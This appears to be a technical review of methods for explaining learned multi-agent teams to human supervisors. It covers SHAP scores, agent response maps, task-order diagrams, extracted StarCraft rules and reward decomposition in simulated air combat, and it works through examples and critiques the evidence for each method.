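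In the version without walls, a unit that leaves one side of the square reappears on the opposite side. Over training, the average distance from a prey to its nearest neighbour fell from 22% of the largest possible distance to 19%. Ten points placed at random would average about 23%. Alignment between nearest neighbours, measured on a scale where 1 means identical headings, rose from 0.65 to 0.82. Random headings would give almost exactly 0.65. These averages include the start of each episode, before groups form. In established flocks, the figures were about 15% and 0.96.

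When Li and colleagues trained prey without predators, no grouping appeared, so the effort penalty alone probably doesn't produce grouping. But when they trained prey with predators and then removed the predators, the prey still lined up. A supervisor who sees a learned team in tight formation therefore can't conclude that the team has detected a threat.

Mi and colleagues distinguish herding, flocking and swirling among prey. Prey herd when predators are present, aligning and drawing closer together. They flock when there are no predators, staying aligned but not drawing closer. They swirl, or move in circles, inside walls, though in the 2023 study they did this only when touching a wall carried a penalty.

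Earlier models usually started from a reason for prey to group. *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (2012) relied on the difficulty of picking one target out of many moving ones. *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack* (2013) explored the "selfish herd" hypothesis, in which each animal tries to keep others between itself and the predator. Li and colleagues wrote neither reason into the reward, but they saw predators slow down when their target joined a flock and catch prey mostly at the edges of flocks.

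### Which inputs drive a unit's turn

Mi and colleagues first rank the prey's inputs with SHAP, a scoring method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the policy's current output and its average output.

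Suppose a prey turns at 20 degrees per second when a predator is both close and on its left, and otherwise goes straight. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, so the average turn is 5 degrees per second. When both conditions hold, the turn is 15 above that average, and SHAP divides this difference between the two inputs. Learning that the predator is close raises the expected turn from 5 to 10, and then learning that it is on the left raises it to 20. In this order, closeness adds 5 and side adds 10. In the opposite order, side adds 5 and closeness adds 10. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each input 7.5.

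With $n$ inputs, and with $v(S)$ for the average output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known, the score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The scores always add up to the difference between the current and average outputs, but a reader can't always tell from them how inputs combine. In the example, each input has an effect only when the other condition also holds, and a reader can't tell that from two equal scores of 7.5.

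A prey has at least 41 inputs, which form more than two trillion possible sets, so software estimates the scores from samples. A common shortcut also treats the inputs as independent, even though they depend on one another in a herd. The software may therefore be scoring the policy on combinations of positions that never occur.

Mi and colleagues scored observations from 50 prey over 500 steps. The nearest predator's position had the largest effect on turning, while no input had much effect on acceleration. The east-west and north-south parts of that position received different scores, although the open field has no preferred direction. Mi and colleagues attribute this to biased data and to the way scores depend on context. The discrepancy is a good reason not to give small differences between scores much weight.

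They then retrained the policy without some of its inputs to test whether those inputs mattered. Prey that never received their neighbours' headings still aligned and grouped, which is surprising because a flock moving in one direction looks as if its members are copying one another. Prey that received no relative positions did not coordinate at all. Fixing the acceleration at its maximum during a run did not break up the groups.

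Retraining shows that prey can learn to align without headings, but the original policy may still use them, and the retrained one may have found a substitute. Supervisors need to know whether a deployed team depends on an input, and to find out, its designers should block that input in the deployed policy. Mi and colleagues also describe the crucial inputs only as "relative position features", which could mean the positions of predators, other prey, or both. If they removed both, the test can't show whether prey group by reacting to predators or to one another.

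Researchers have also applied SHAP to policies that fly real drones, though with weaker checks. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control*, flew up to 16 quadrotors with a learned policy that gives a weight to each of a drone's six nearest neighbours. To explain the weights, they fitted a simpler model to them and used SHAP to score that model's inputs. Distance and nearness rank mattered most, and a neighbour about to hit an obstacle received more weight even when the drone itself was safe. But the simpler model captured only about 62% of the variation in the weights, and the scores describe that model, not the policy. Zhou and colleagues say that they found associations, and that showing causation would require targeted interventions.

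### The Agent Response Map

Knowing that prey react to the nearest predator doesn't show where the group will end up. For that, Mi and colleagues built the Agent Response Map:

1. Freeze the simulation at one moment.
2. Place a virtual prey at a point on the field. The real units can't sense it, so it doesn't change what they do.
3. Work out what a prey at that point would observe, and feed this to the policy.
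4. Colour the point according to the output, such as the turn rate.
5. Repeat for every other point.

The observation includes the virtual prey's own heading and speed, so the person drawing the map has to choose values for both, and different values could give a different map. The same procedure works with the critic, the part of the training program that estimates future reward. The map then shows where the critic's estimates are high.

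On the maps of turn rate, the lines where the colour changed abruptly matched the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides the field into one region per predator. Each region contains every point nearer to its predator than to any other, and points on the boundary are equally far from their two nearest predators.

With two predators on an open field, the boundary is a straight line halfway between them. If predator A is at (0, 0) and predator B is at (10, 0), in metres, it is the line $x = 5$. Suppose three prey are heading north, 4 metres above the line that joins the predators.

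| Prey's position | Distance to A | Distance to B | Turn away from the nearest predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5.0 m | 8.1 m | Right, towards the boundary |
| (5, 4) | 6.4 m | 6.4 m | None, since the two are equally near |
| (7, 4) | 8.1 m | 5.0 m | Left, towards the boundary |

All three end up close together near $x = 5$ and heading roughly north, even if none of them has reacted to another. This explains how herding can emerge from a reward that has no term for it, and why prey can herd without knowing their neighbours' headings.

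The boundary doesn't explain flocking, because the trained prey still align when there are no predators and therefore no boundary. They must also be responding to one another in some way that these maps of turn rate don't show.

Mi and colleagues measured how sharply the turn rate changes from point to point, and found values of about 40 near the boundary and below 5 elsewhere. The high values near the boundary are weaker evidence than they seem, because the prey's inputs list predators from nearest to farthest. When a prey crosses the boundary, predators A and B swap places in the list, so the input jumps there. Even an untrained network might show a jump at the boundary, and mapping one would show how much of the effect comes from the sorting. The low values elsewhere are more informative, because the list of neighbouring prey also changes order across the field and the policy hardly reacts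 to that.

The other check followed real prey while the researchers held the predators still, let them hunt, then held them still again. The prey settled about 0.05 from the boundary in the simulator's units, drifted while the predators moved, and returned within 30 seconds after they stopped. The prey drifted further and recovered more slowly when predators could move twice as fast as they could. Three classic rule-based flocking models settled at about 0.10, and a sudden push sent all three beyond 0.15, while the learned prey stayed within that distance. If the arena was 2 metres wide with three predators, as in 2023, a prey placed at random would be very roughly 0.2 metres from the boundary. The learned prey are clearly closer than that, which is the better evidence that they gather there.

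In the walled version, Mi and colleagues set every prey's input to show the nearest predator exactly at the prey's own position, so there was no direction to flee. The prey settled into a steady swirl, and the critic gave lower values to positions closer to a wall. Swirling therefore seems to be a way to keep moving without hitting the walls.

They also mapped a cooperative task in which robots spread out to fill a shape, either a star or the letter B. A robot scores 1 if it is inside the shape, has avoided collisions and is close to a weighted centre of the cells around it, and 0 otherwise. At first the critic gave its highest values to the empty middle of the shape. As robots filled it, the highest values moved out to the edge. The pattern held for the B even with noise added to the robots' observations. This result is less surprising, because the reward was designed to make robots explore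 empty areas and the observations list the unoccupied cells, so it is useful mostly as a test of the map on a fairly predictable case.

### What a commander could do with the map

Suppose a commander has a team of scouting drones that learned to evade interceptors in the same way. Once the designers have found the boundary rule, a display could draw the boundary from the interceptors' positions, without running the policy again. The commander could see roughly where the drones would gather, although the boundary is long and the rule doesn't show which part of it they will choose.

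The commander could also notice when the drones don't gather at the boundary. Measures taken from tracks alone can show that a formation has changed, but the boundary shows where the drones should be, so a departure from it is more informative. Prey drift off the boundary whenever predators manoeuvre, so an alarm with a fixed distance limit would often go off during normal behaviour. An alarm that waited until 30 seconds after the interceptors stopped would give fewer false alarms, but interceptors in a real pursuit may not stop.

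A departure has at least two possible causes, the drone's sensor and its policy, and drawing the map twice could help tell them apart. If the sensor misses interceptor B, the drone will react only to A and may fly straight past the boundary. Its turn will look wrong on a map drawn from the commander's picture of the field but normal on one drawn from the drone's own observations, which points to the sensor rather than the policy. Mi and colleagues didn't try this, but it follows from how the map works.

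A team can also fail while doing exactly what the map predicts. In the two-predator example, if both predators move 4 metres east, the boundary moves with them to $x = 9$ and the prey follow. An opponent who worked out this rule could steer the whole team into an ambush without raising an alarm, because every drone would still be on the boundary. The commander therefore has to judge whether the predicted behaviour is a good idea.

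The method also has practical obstacles. A supervisor can't draw a map for an enemy's swarm or a sealed commercial product, because the method needs the policy. It also needs the units' observations, which must arrive over the same radio links that may be failing. Each map covers one moment and is out of date as soon as the real units move. If a policy has memory, someone would have to invent a past for each virtual unit. The prey networks avoid this problem because they have no memory.

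Mi and colleagues tested the map on simulated agents but not with supervisors. Its coloured field and sharp lines could help a supervisor spot a failing team, or they could make every team look as if it had a plan. Comparing how often supervisors miss failures and raise false alarms with and without the map would show which effect it has.

### Looking inside the network

SHAP scores and response maps use only a policy's inputs and outputs. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) proposed also examining the internal activity of trained team policies with existing tools for image and language models. They hoped to identify subgroups within a team and to steer swarms by changing that activity directly. They reported no experiments, and warned that such methods can produce illusions and that nobody has a true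 explanation to check the results against.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained an agent to cook with partners who were fast or slow at each of two jobs. A linear readout of the agent's memory could estimate a partner's speeds, and the estimates improved as the episode went on. They were much less accurate for agents that couldn't choose which job the partner did. A similar readout might one day show that a drone has registered a slow teammate, but the evidence comes from a single cooking game. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the internal features of a separate language model to tag what agents write and to track how their behaviour changes over training. This method suits agents that write text, and most drone policies don't produce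 any.

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, looked for subgroups among 12 trained agents by measuring how far each pair's internal activity varied together. They recovered all six planted pairs in all five runs. When two agents swapped groups during training, the method detected the new grouping, while the reward dipped briefly and then returned to its old level. In a control, agents trained separately to copy the same rule behaved alike 98% of the time. Clustering them by behaviour produced three groups whose members had no link to each other, while the internal measure correctly found no groups.

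That control worked only because Berg and colleagues gave each agent its own random inputs. With shared inputs, the false groups appeared in the internal measure too. This casts doubt on the main result. Members of a group received the same target as an input, and these targets were the only inputs that changed between episodes, so the members' internal activity would probably have varied together even without training. Drones flying side by side sense much the same scene, so a supervisor using this method could easily mistake a shared view for a hidden subgroup.

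## Search-and-rescue robots summarised by task order and by answers to questions

A response map shows how one unit would act at each point on a field. A commander of rescue robots would more often want to know which robots will put out the fire, which will reach the victim, and in what order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises the behaviour of learned teams in these terms, using records of which tasks each robot completed. Like the measures taken from tracks, the method needs no access to the policy.

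The robots operate in small simulated grid worlds and act on local observations. In the rescue task, a robot sees only the squares next to it. The robots have no shared clock, so each record gives the order of one robot's tasks but not when its teammates finished theirs. The software has to reconstruct the team's behaviour from these records.

### Drawing one mission as a diagram

Boggess and colleagues use a Hasse diagram, a standard way to draw a set of items when only some pairs have a known order. Each box is a task, labelled with the robots that completed it, and an arrow means that one task came before another. The software builds the diagram in four steps:

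1. Draw an empty starting box.
2. Go through the first robot's tasks in order. Draw a box for each task, with an arrow from the robot's previous task, or from the starting box if this is its first.
3. Do the same for every other robot. If a task already has a box, add the robot's label to that box.
4. Delete any arrow whose two ends are also connected by a longer route.

Suppose robot 1 puts out a fire (A) and then helps rescue a victim (C). Robot 2 checks the stairs (B) and then helps rescue the same victim. The first record gives start → A → C. The second adds start → B → C and puts robot 2's label on C. A and B both come before C, but no route leads from either to the other, so their order is unknown. If a third robot only helps with the victim, step 3 draws an arrow from the start straight to C. Step 4 then deletes it, because the routes through A and B already show that C came after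 the start.

The shared task connects the two records. Boggess and colleagues assume that robots working on a task together finish it at the same moment, so A must have come before robot 2 finished C, even though robot 2 never saw the fire. Robots that share no tasks are on separate branches, and the diagram does not order tasks on different branches.

When the order of two tasks is unknown, either order might work, or the order might matter and nobody recorded it. Synchronised clocks would show which task came first in a given mission, but not whether it had to come first.

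For a single episode, Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct and complete. Let $T_i$ be robot $i$'s list of tasks in order. Take any route $\rho$ through the diagram, cross out the tasks that robot $i$ had no part in, and call what remains $\rho_i$. The two properties are

$$\text{correct: } \rho_i \sqsubseteq T_i \text{ for every } \rho \text{ and } i \qquad\quad \text{complete: for every } i, \text{ some } \rho \text{ has } \rho_i = T_i$$

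where $\sqsubseteq$ means that the tasks appear in the same order, possibly with gaps. On the route start → A → C, robot 1's part is A, C, which is its whole list, and robot 2's part is just C. The argument for completeness is short. The software draws an arrow between every two consecutive tasks of each robot, and it deletes an arrow only when another route connects the same boxes, so no robot's sequence is lost.

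The proof covers only what happened, and a supervisor might read more than that into an arrow. For example, Robot 1 may have gone to the fire first only because it was closer. Someone watching for trouble would also want to know how long each task took and which tasks nobody finished, but the diagram shows neither. A robot that gets stuck on the stairs for ten minutes but eventually checks them produces the same diagram as one that checks them in ten seconds.

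### Why the next mission gives a different diagram

Learned policies usually choose actions with some randomness, so the same team can divide up or order the same tasks differently each time it runs. In the largest rescue setting, with nine robots and seven tasks, each of 100 episodes produced a different diagram.

To show what a team is likely to do, Boggess and colleagues suggest simulating many episodes and presenting a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. Choosing the most frequent doesn't work when every diagram occurs once. They note that the 100 diagrams had only six different numbers of arrows, but diagrams with the same number of arrows can show opposite orders. Start → A → B → C and start → C → B → A, for example, both have three arrows. Counting how often one particular task came before another, such as the fire before the victim, would be more useful because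 pairs recur even when whole diagrams don't.

The variety also affects the headline result on size. The diagram for this setting had 8 boxes, against 534 for the baseline, which draws a separate graph for each robot showing every task sequence it followed. But the 8 boxes are just the seven tasks plus the starting box, and they describe one episode, while the 534 describe all 100. Drawing all 100 diagrams would take 800 boxes. The summary is smaller mainly because it shows much less, which is fine if someone has chosen the right episode to show. (Choosing well is also the main difficulty with summaries made of recorded episodes.)

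### How the software answers questions

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) presents methods for answering three kinds of question a supervisor may have about a team under central control: "When", "Why not" and "What". The 2026 paper extends these methods to robots that act separately.

A typical "When" question is "When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim?" The software simulates many episodes, draws a diagram for each, and describes points in them with yes-or-no facts. It then looks for the shortest rule that covers the points at which the robots complete the task and excludes the others. Here is a made-up example with four points:

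| Fire out | Stairs checked | Obstacle removed | Robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two rows differ only in the obstacle, so the software can merge them into "fire out and stairs checked". It can't shorten the rule to "fire out", because the third row would then fit, or to "stairs checked", because the fourth would. The software does this merging, called Boolean minimisation, with the standard Quine–McCluskey algorithm. A template then turns the rule into a sentence.

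The shortest rule can be wrong about situations that never came up in simulation. If the fourth row were missing, "stairs checked" would fit all the remaining rows, and the answer would leave out the fire, even though nobody would have seen the robots rescue anyone while it was burning. A supervisor should treat the answer as a description of the simulated episodes, especially if the real mission looks unusual.

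The software records unknown task order as a separate kind of fact. Suppose robot 3 removes the obstacle and shares no tasks with the others. The diagram doesn't show whether this happened before or after the rescue. The software marks the obstacle as uncertain and, to be cautious, treats it as already removed when it searches for the rule. If the obstacle appears in the rule, the template uses "may" for it and "must" for the rest: the fire must be out, the stairs must be checked, and the obstacle may need to be removed.

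For a "Why not" question, the supervisor describes a situation in which the robots didn't do the task. The software compares that situation with those in which they did and finds the smallest set of missing conditions. For example, if the fire is out but no other condition is met, the answer might be that someone still needs to check the stairs.

Answering "What do the robots do after checking the stairs?" requires no minimisation. The published procedure lists tasks directly after the stairs in a diagram as things that will happen next, and tasks with no known order relative to the stairs as things that may happen. But it pools these lists over all episodes, so if the robots go to the fire next in half the episodes and to the victim in the other half, the answer lists both as things that will happen next. In the largest food-gathering setting, the answer listed eight of the nine tasks as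 certain to follow, which makes it almost useless as a forecast.

The "must" in a "When" answer needs similar care, because it describes the policy's habits rather than what the world requires. If robot 1 always passes the fire on its way to the victim, the answer may well be that the fire must be out before the rescue. A commander considering sending robot 1 straight to the victim needs to know whether the rescue would fail, and the best way to find out is to simulate that order. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with "what if" simulations, with self-driving cars as an application. The method improved perceived correctness by at least 7.7% and, for four models, goal prediction by 23%, but predictions of the agents' actions were about as accurate as with other methods.

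### When every condition is a "may"

The length of a "When" answer depends heavily on how much the robots work together. These are the figures for the largest setting in each simulation, with policies trained centrally and run separately:

| Simulation | Robots | Tasks | Certain conditions | Uncertain conditions | Baseline conditions, all given as certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
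| Food gathering | 9 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Opening doors for each other | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 | 153 | 267 |

All 153 conditions in the warehouse were uncertain. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to robots working at very different times, and the size of the diagrams supports this explanation. A warehouse diagram had 20 boxes and an average of 19 arrows, the fewest that can connect that many boxes, so no two branches joined at a shared task. Each robot collected and delivered its own items, and its record was not linked to any other robot's.

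An answer with 153 uncertain conditions is better than the baseline's 267 supposedly certain ones, which could mislead a supervisor, but nobody could use either answer during a mission. Synchronised clocks would help a great deal. Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, expected answers for separately acting robots to become too long and hoped to condense them with a language model, though she recognised that the model might alter crucial information.

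The designers also have to list in advance which facts are relevant to each task. In the worst case, the time for Boolean minimisation grows roughly as $3^n/\ln n$ for $n$ facts, which is about 26,000 steps for 10 facts and more than a billion for 20. In the 2022 experiments by Boggess and colleagues, answering a "When" question about 19 robots took under four seconds with a filtered list of facts, but had not finished after an hour with an unfiltered one.

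Filtering can hide the cause of a failure. If a rescue stalls because a radio has failed, and the state of the radio isn't on the list, the answer to "Why not?" can't include it. The software will look for a difference among the facts it has, and may well give an unfinished task as the reason. A supervisor could then send a robot to check some stairs when the problem is the radio.

### Better answers from participants

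Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people with an average age of about 23, recruited through university mailing lists. Each person answered questions such as which robots were most likely to do a task and whether one task always had to come before another, six with the new summaries and six with the baseline. They received a bonus for correct answers.

Participants answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. The software had converted the diagram into a table of which robot did which task and a list of ordering rules, and it showed participants the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes with their likelihoods. The study is therefore evidence for the table and the rules, but it didn't test whether people can read the diagram itself.

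Boggess and colleagues suggest a good reason for the improvement. The baseline highlights each robot's most likely sequence separately, and those sequences may not belong together. For instance, suppose a team has three plans:

| Robot 1 starts with | Robot 2 starts with | Share of missions |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Stairs | 40% |
| Stairs | Fire | 30% |
| Victim | Fire | 30% |

The fire is the most likely first task for both robot 1 (40%) and robot 2 (60%). Someone reading the two graphs would expect both robots to start at the fire, which never happens. A summary that shows complete plans for the whole team avoids this mistake.

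Ratings are a poor way to choose between summaries. Of seven qualities, including understanding, satisfaction and trust, people rated the new summaries higher only on completeness, even though the researchers had told them their own scores before they gave the ratings. In the 2022 study of 116 people, participants answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with a chart of who did what and in what order, compared with 0.9 with an animation of the same mission, but they again rated only completeness higher.

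The explanation study tested the answers to questions on 21 people, using a rescue with four robots and four tasks. Participants did much better with the new answers on all three kinds of question, with an average gain between 2.2 and 3.0 times the standard deviation of individual gains. All seven ratings also improved, and participants did not take longer to respond.

Some of this gain probably comes from the choice of questions. In one example, participants were asked whether a robot would succeed and could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no". In another, they were asked for every task that could happen next. The baseline lists only conditions and tasks that are certain, so a participant using it had little basis for answering "maybe" or for picking a task that might happen. The study shows that people can use information about uncertainty when they have it, but not that the new answers would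 be this much better on questions that both methods could answer.

Neither study asked participants to decide whether to intervene. A participant could know that the robots normally deal with the fire before the victim and still not know whether a robot on the stairs is stuck. Participants also didn't have to watch a moving team, and a wrong answer cost them only a bonus. Even without those pressures, people using the new summaries got nearly 30% of the questions wrong.

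Task order could still provide a useful warning. Suppose the robots reach the victim before the fire is out in 2% of successful missions and 40% of failing ones. That order would then be 20 times as likely in a failing mission as in a successful one, which is about as strong as a cue had to be in the earlier example. Boggess and colleagues didn't compare successful missions with failed ones, so the real figures are unknown. Designers couldn't simply sound an alarm whenever a diagram looked new, because every diagram was new in the largest rescue setting.

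### MEASE: rules for when to do what

*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team's actions in more detail. In its main example, set in the war game StarCraft II, four tanks have to reach a target and defeat enemy units. The researchers trained the tanks until they won more than 90% of the time, then recorded 1,000 episodes.

Their software reduces these records to a few rules. It first groups similar events, where an event records which tank did what and when, and then groups similar episodes. In this scenario, 37,647 events became 8,012 patterns, and the episodes became 48. It then averages the events within short intervals, keeps only actions that at least two tanks take, and merges consecutive repeats. One winning strategy comes out like this:

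| Time steps | What at least two tanks do | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Move west | Keep away from the enemies |
| 4–6 | Move south and north | Spread out |
| 7–9 | Move west | Keep away from the enemies |
| 10–12 | Move east | Advance |
| 13–30 | Attack enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn | Concentrate fire on one at a time |

A commander could read these rules in seconds, but they give times and actions without conditions. The software receives no information about enemy positions, so a person probably supplied the interpretation "away from the enemies" after looking at the map. A "When" answer from Boggess and colleagues instead gives the conditions for a task but not the time.

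The rules can also obscure the most important event. In a longer scenario, the same four tanks travel through eight points, and the software condenses 254 time steps into 26 lines. From step 77 onwards, every line combines a movement with "no-op" (no action). In StarCraft simulations of this kind, a unit normally takes no action only after it has been destroyed, so the team had probably lost at least two of its four tanks in the fight just before. A supervisor would want to see that loss at the top of the summary, in plain words.

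### Running the explanation

Wai and colleagues tested whether the rules were accurate by having the tanks follow them instead of the learned policy, in ten runs of 1,000 episodes each.

| What controlled the tanks | Missions won |
|---|---|
| Learned policy | 93.7% |
| Extracted rules | 93.2% |
| Rules with "south, north" changed to "west, north" at step 4 | 88.1% |
| Rules with "west" changed to "north, west" at step 8 | 69.9% |
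| Rules without the spreading out | 19.8% |

The rules won 93.2% of missions, which is more than 99% of the learned policy's win rate. The abstract understates this as 93% of the original performance.

Running an explanation tests its fidelity, meaning how well it matches what the policy does, because an explanation that omits something essential should lose. People who rate explanations may never notice that a clear and plausible one is wrong. Here the test showed that the spreading manoeuvre was essential, although it lasts only three time steps and could easily look like a minor detail. Without it, the tanks lost four missions in five.

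But a good score shows only that the rules are enough to win, and the policy may be winning in another way. Suppose the policy is "attack the nearest enemy". If the enemies always start in the same places, it will always attack them in the order 1, 4, 2, 3, and a script with that fixed order will win just as often. If the enemies start somewhere else, the policy will adapt. A supervisor who had learned the script would then see the tanks depart from it and might intervene when nothing was wrong.

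StarCraft scenarios are probably vulnerable to this. *SMACv2* (2022) reports on policies that received only a unit's own number and the current time step, so they couldn't react to an enemy or a teammate. They still won often in many scenarios of an older StarCraft benchmark, and in the easy ones they did as well as policies with normal observations. Since a fixed script can win these scenarios, a win is weak evidence about how a policy responds to what it sees.

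Wai and colleagues classify their StarCraft scenarios as having little randomness. They also extracted rules from two physical tasks with random starting positions, one of which has three robots balance a ball on a platform, but they report the execution test only for the StarCraft tanks. The test would have been much harder to pass on the balancing task, since a script can't adjust to the ball's position. A stricter test would change the starting positions, run the policy and the rules side by side, and count how often they choose the same action.

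Wai and colleagues also asked 31 people to watch ten recorded games, first without the explanations and then with them. The median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. Viewers could check whether the rules matched the game they had just seen, but not whether the tanks would behave that way in the next one. The study did not compare the explanations with an alternative or ask viewers to predict anything. The earlier version of the method, described in *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024), also relied on ratings. DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, supported the earlier work and collaborated on MEASE, so a test with military supervisors may be feasible.

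The altered rules could also help commanders estimate how much damage a needless intervention would do, because each alteration is in effect an intervention at a known moment. The change at step 4 lowered performance by about 5 percentage points, and the one at step 8 lowered it by about 23. Supervisors otherwise have to guess the damage, but they could estimate it if they had such figures for many orders and moments. The figures for the tanks may be too high, because a script can't react to a disturbance, while the learned policy might recover from it. Giving the same bad orders to tanks that otherwise follow the learned policy would produce a better estimate.

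## Simulated air combat teams and the tools used to explain them

The rules extracted from the StarCraft tanks described what the team did and when, but not the expected reward. Several groups that train simulated fighter aircraft have tried to show expected reward as well, mostly by splitting the reward into parts with plain names.

In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) reviewed explanation methods for learned teams and adapted several to simulated air combat. They argue that a lack of explainability limits the use of these policies in sensitive military settings, because people need explanations to trust the policies, ensure safety and check that the tactics fit human strategy. They offer their analyses for strategic planning and for training military personnel, both of which leave time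 to study a replay. SUPSI, the Swiss university behind the work, says the research grew out of a long collaboration with Switzerland's defence department and won a best-paper award at a NATO symposium.

### Fighter aircraft that take orders from a second policy

A second paper from the same group, *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), shows how such a team works. Its two types of simulated aircraft are based on the Dassault Rafale, a French fighter, but stay at a constant altitude.

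| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 900 knots | 600 knots |
| Fastest turn | 5° per second | 3.5° per second |
| Cannon range | 2 km | 4.5 km |
| Hit probability in the cannon's zone | 70% | 85% |
| Rockets | Yes | No |

The number of aircraft is adjustable. In the group's earlier version, *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (2023), the aircraft learned to fight two against two, and the policy that gives them orders trained in fights of three against three.

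Each aircraft type has one policy for fighting and one for escaping, shared by all aircraft of that type. Selmonaj and colleagues trained the fight policy in five stages. Its opponents at first hovered in place, then moved and fired at random, then followed hand-written combat rules. In the last two stages it fought earlier versions of itself. The researchers then froze the fight and escape policies and trained another policy to choose between them. They call it the commander, but it is software, so "command policy" is clearer here. It orders each aircraft to escape, attack its nearest opponent, or attack its second-nearest opponent. An order lasts until something important happens, such as the loss of an aircraft, or for about ten time steps, which is about one second at the simulator's usual step of 0.1 seconds.

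Selmonaj and colleagues say that this layered structure makes the system more explainable because analysts can study each layer. The orders are easier to read than streams of headings and speeds. A supervisor who sees "escape" next to an aircraft knows why it has just turned away. But an aircraft ordered to escape can still fire. The command policy is also a neural network, so its orders come without reasons. It runs separately for each aircraft and doesn't receive the orders it has given to the others. Two aircraft could therefore chase the same opponent and leave another opponent unchallenged, and there is no team plan for a supervisor to check.

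The command policy receives positions, speeds and angles, but not an aircraft's remaining ammunition or type. It therefore has no direct way to avoid ordering an aircraft with an empty cannon to attack. If the display showed remaining ammunition next to each order, a supervisor could catch this mistake without any explanation of the network.

The simulation is also much simpler than a real fight. Besides holding altitude constant, it assumes perfect information, so the kind of misidentification that led Patriot crews to fire on friendly aircraft can't occur. According to SUPSI, the group's 2025 follow-up, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduces a three-dimensional simulation.

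### Splitting the expected reward

Reward decomposition, as *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it, breaks a reward into parts that represent different aspects of the task. A policy tries to maximise its expected return, the total reward it can expect from now on. Since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, the return splits into the same parts:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a) \qquad\quad Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_{c,t} \,\Big|\, s, a\Big]$$

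Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $r_{c,t}$ is the reward of type $c$ at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training keeps a separate estimate for each part and moves it towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is the action that the whole policy would take there. Every part has to use the same $a'$. If each part assumed its own favourite next action, the parts would describe incompatible futures and could add up to more than any policy can earn.

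As an example, take an aircraft that meets an enemy on its way to an objective. It earns 10 points for reaching the objective and 10 for destroying the enemy, and loses 10 if the enemy destroys it. If it presses on, it has an 80% chance of reaching the objective and a 20% chance of being lost. If it attacks, it has a 70% chance of destroying the enemy, a 30% chance of being lost, and a 50% chance of still reaching the objective. Ignoring $\gamma$, the two parts are:

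| Action | Objective | Combat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Attack | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Attack minus press on | −3 | +6 | +3 |

The policy attacks because the 6 points it gains in combat outweigh the 3 it gives up on the objective. Comparing the actions is essential because a chart showing only the "attack" row would suggest that the aircraft is attacking mainly for the objective, when the objective is the reason not to attack.

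A commander could use this split to decide whether to step in. If the objective matters $w$ times as much as the designers assumed, pressing on is worth $8w - 2$ and attacking is worth $5w + 4$. These are equal at $w = 2$, so a commander who thinks the objective matters more than twice as much as the designers assumed has good reason to order the aircraft to press on. Few explanation methods help this directly with the decision to intervene. However, the values are calculated on the assumption that the old policy flies the rest of the mission, so an aircraft ordered past one enemy may turn to attack the next.

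The split is much less useful when the estimates are wrong. If the enemy is a decoy, the policy may still predict 4 points from combat, and the chart will look the same as for a real enemy. Comparing forecasts with results would give a better warning. Suppose the policy predicts that it will win 70% of its attacks but has won only 2 of the last 10. If the forecasts were accurate and the attacks independent, a result that bad would occur about once in 600 sets of ten.

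### What the parts leave out

Some tools break down only the rewards a policy has already received. *BVR Sim* (2026), an air combat simulator, can report each reward term separately for diagnosis and plotting. This helps designers find mistakes in the reward, but it is less informative than breaking down the expected return, because it comes after the decision and doesn't show what reward the rejected action would have received.

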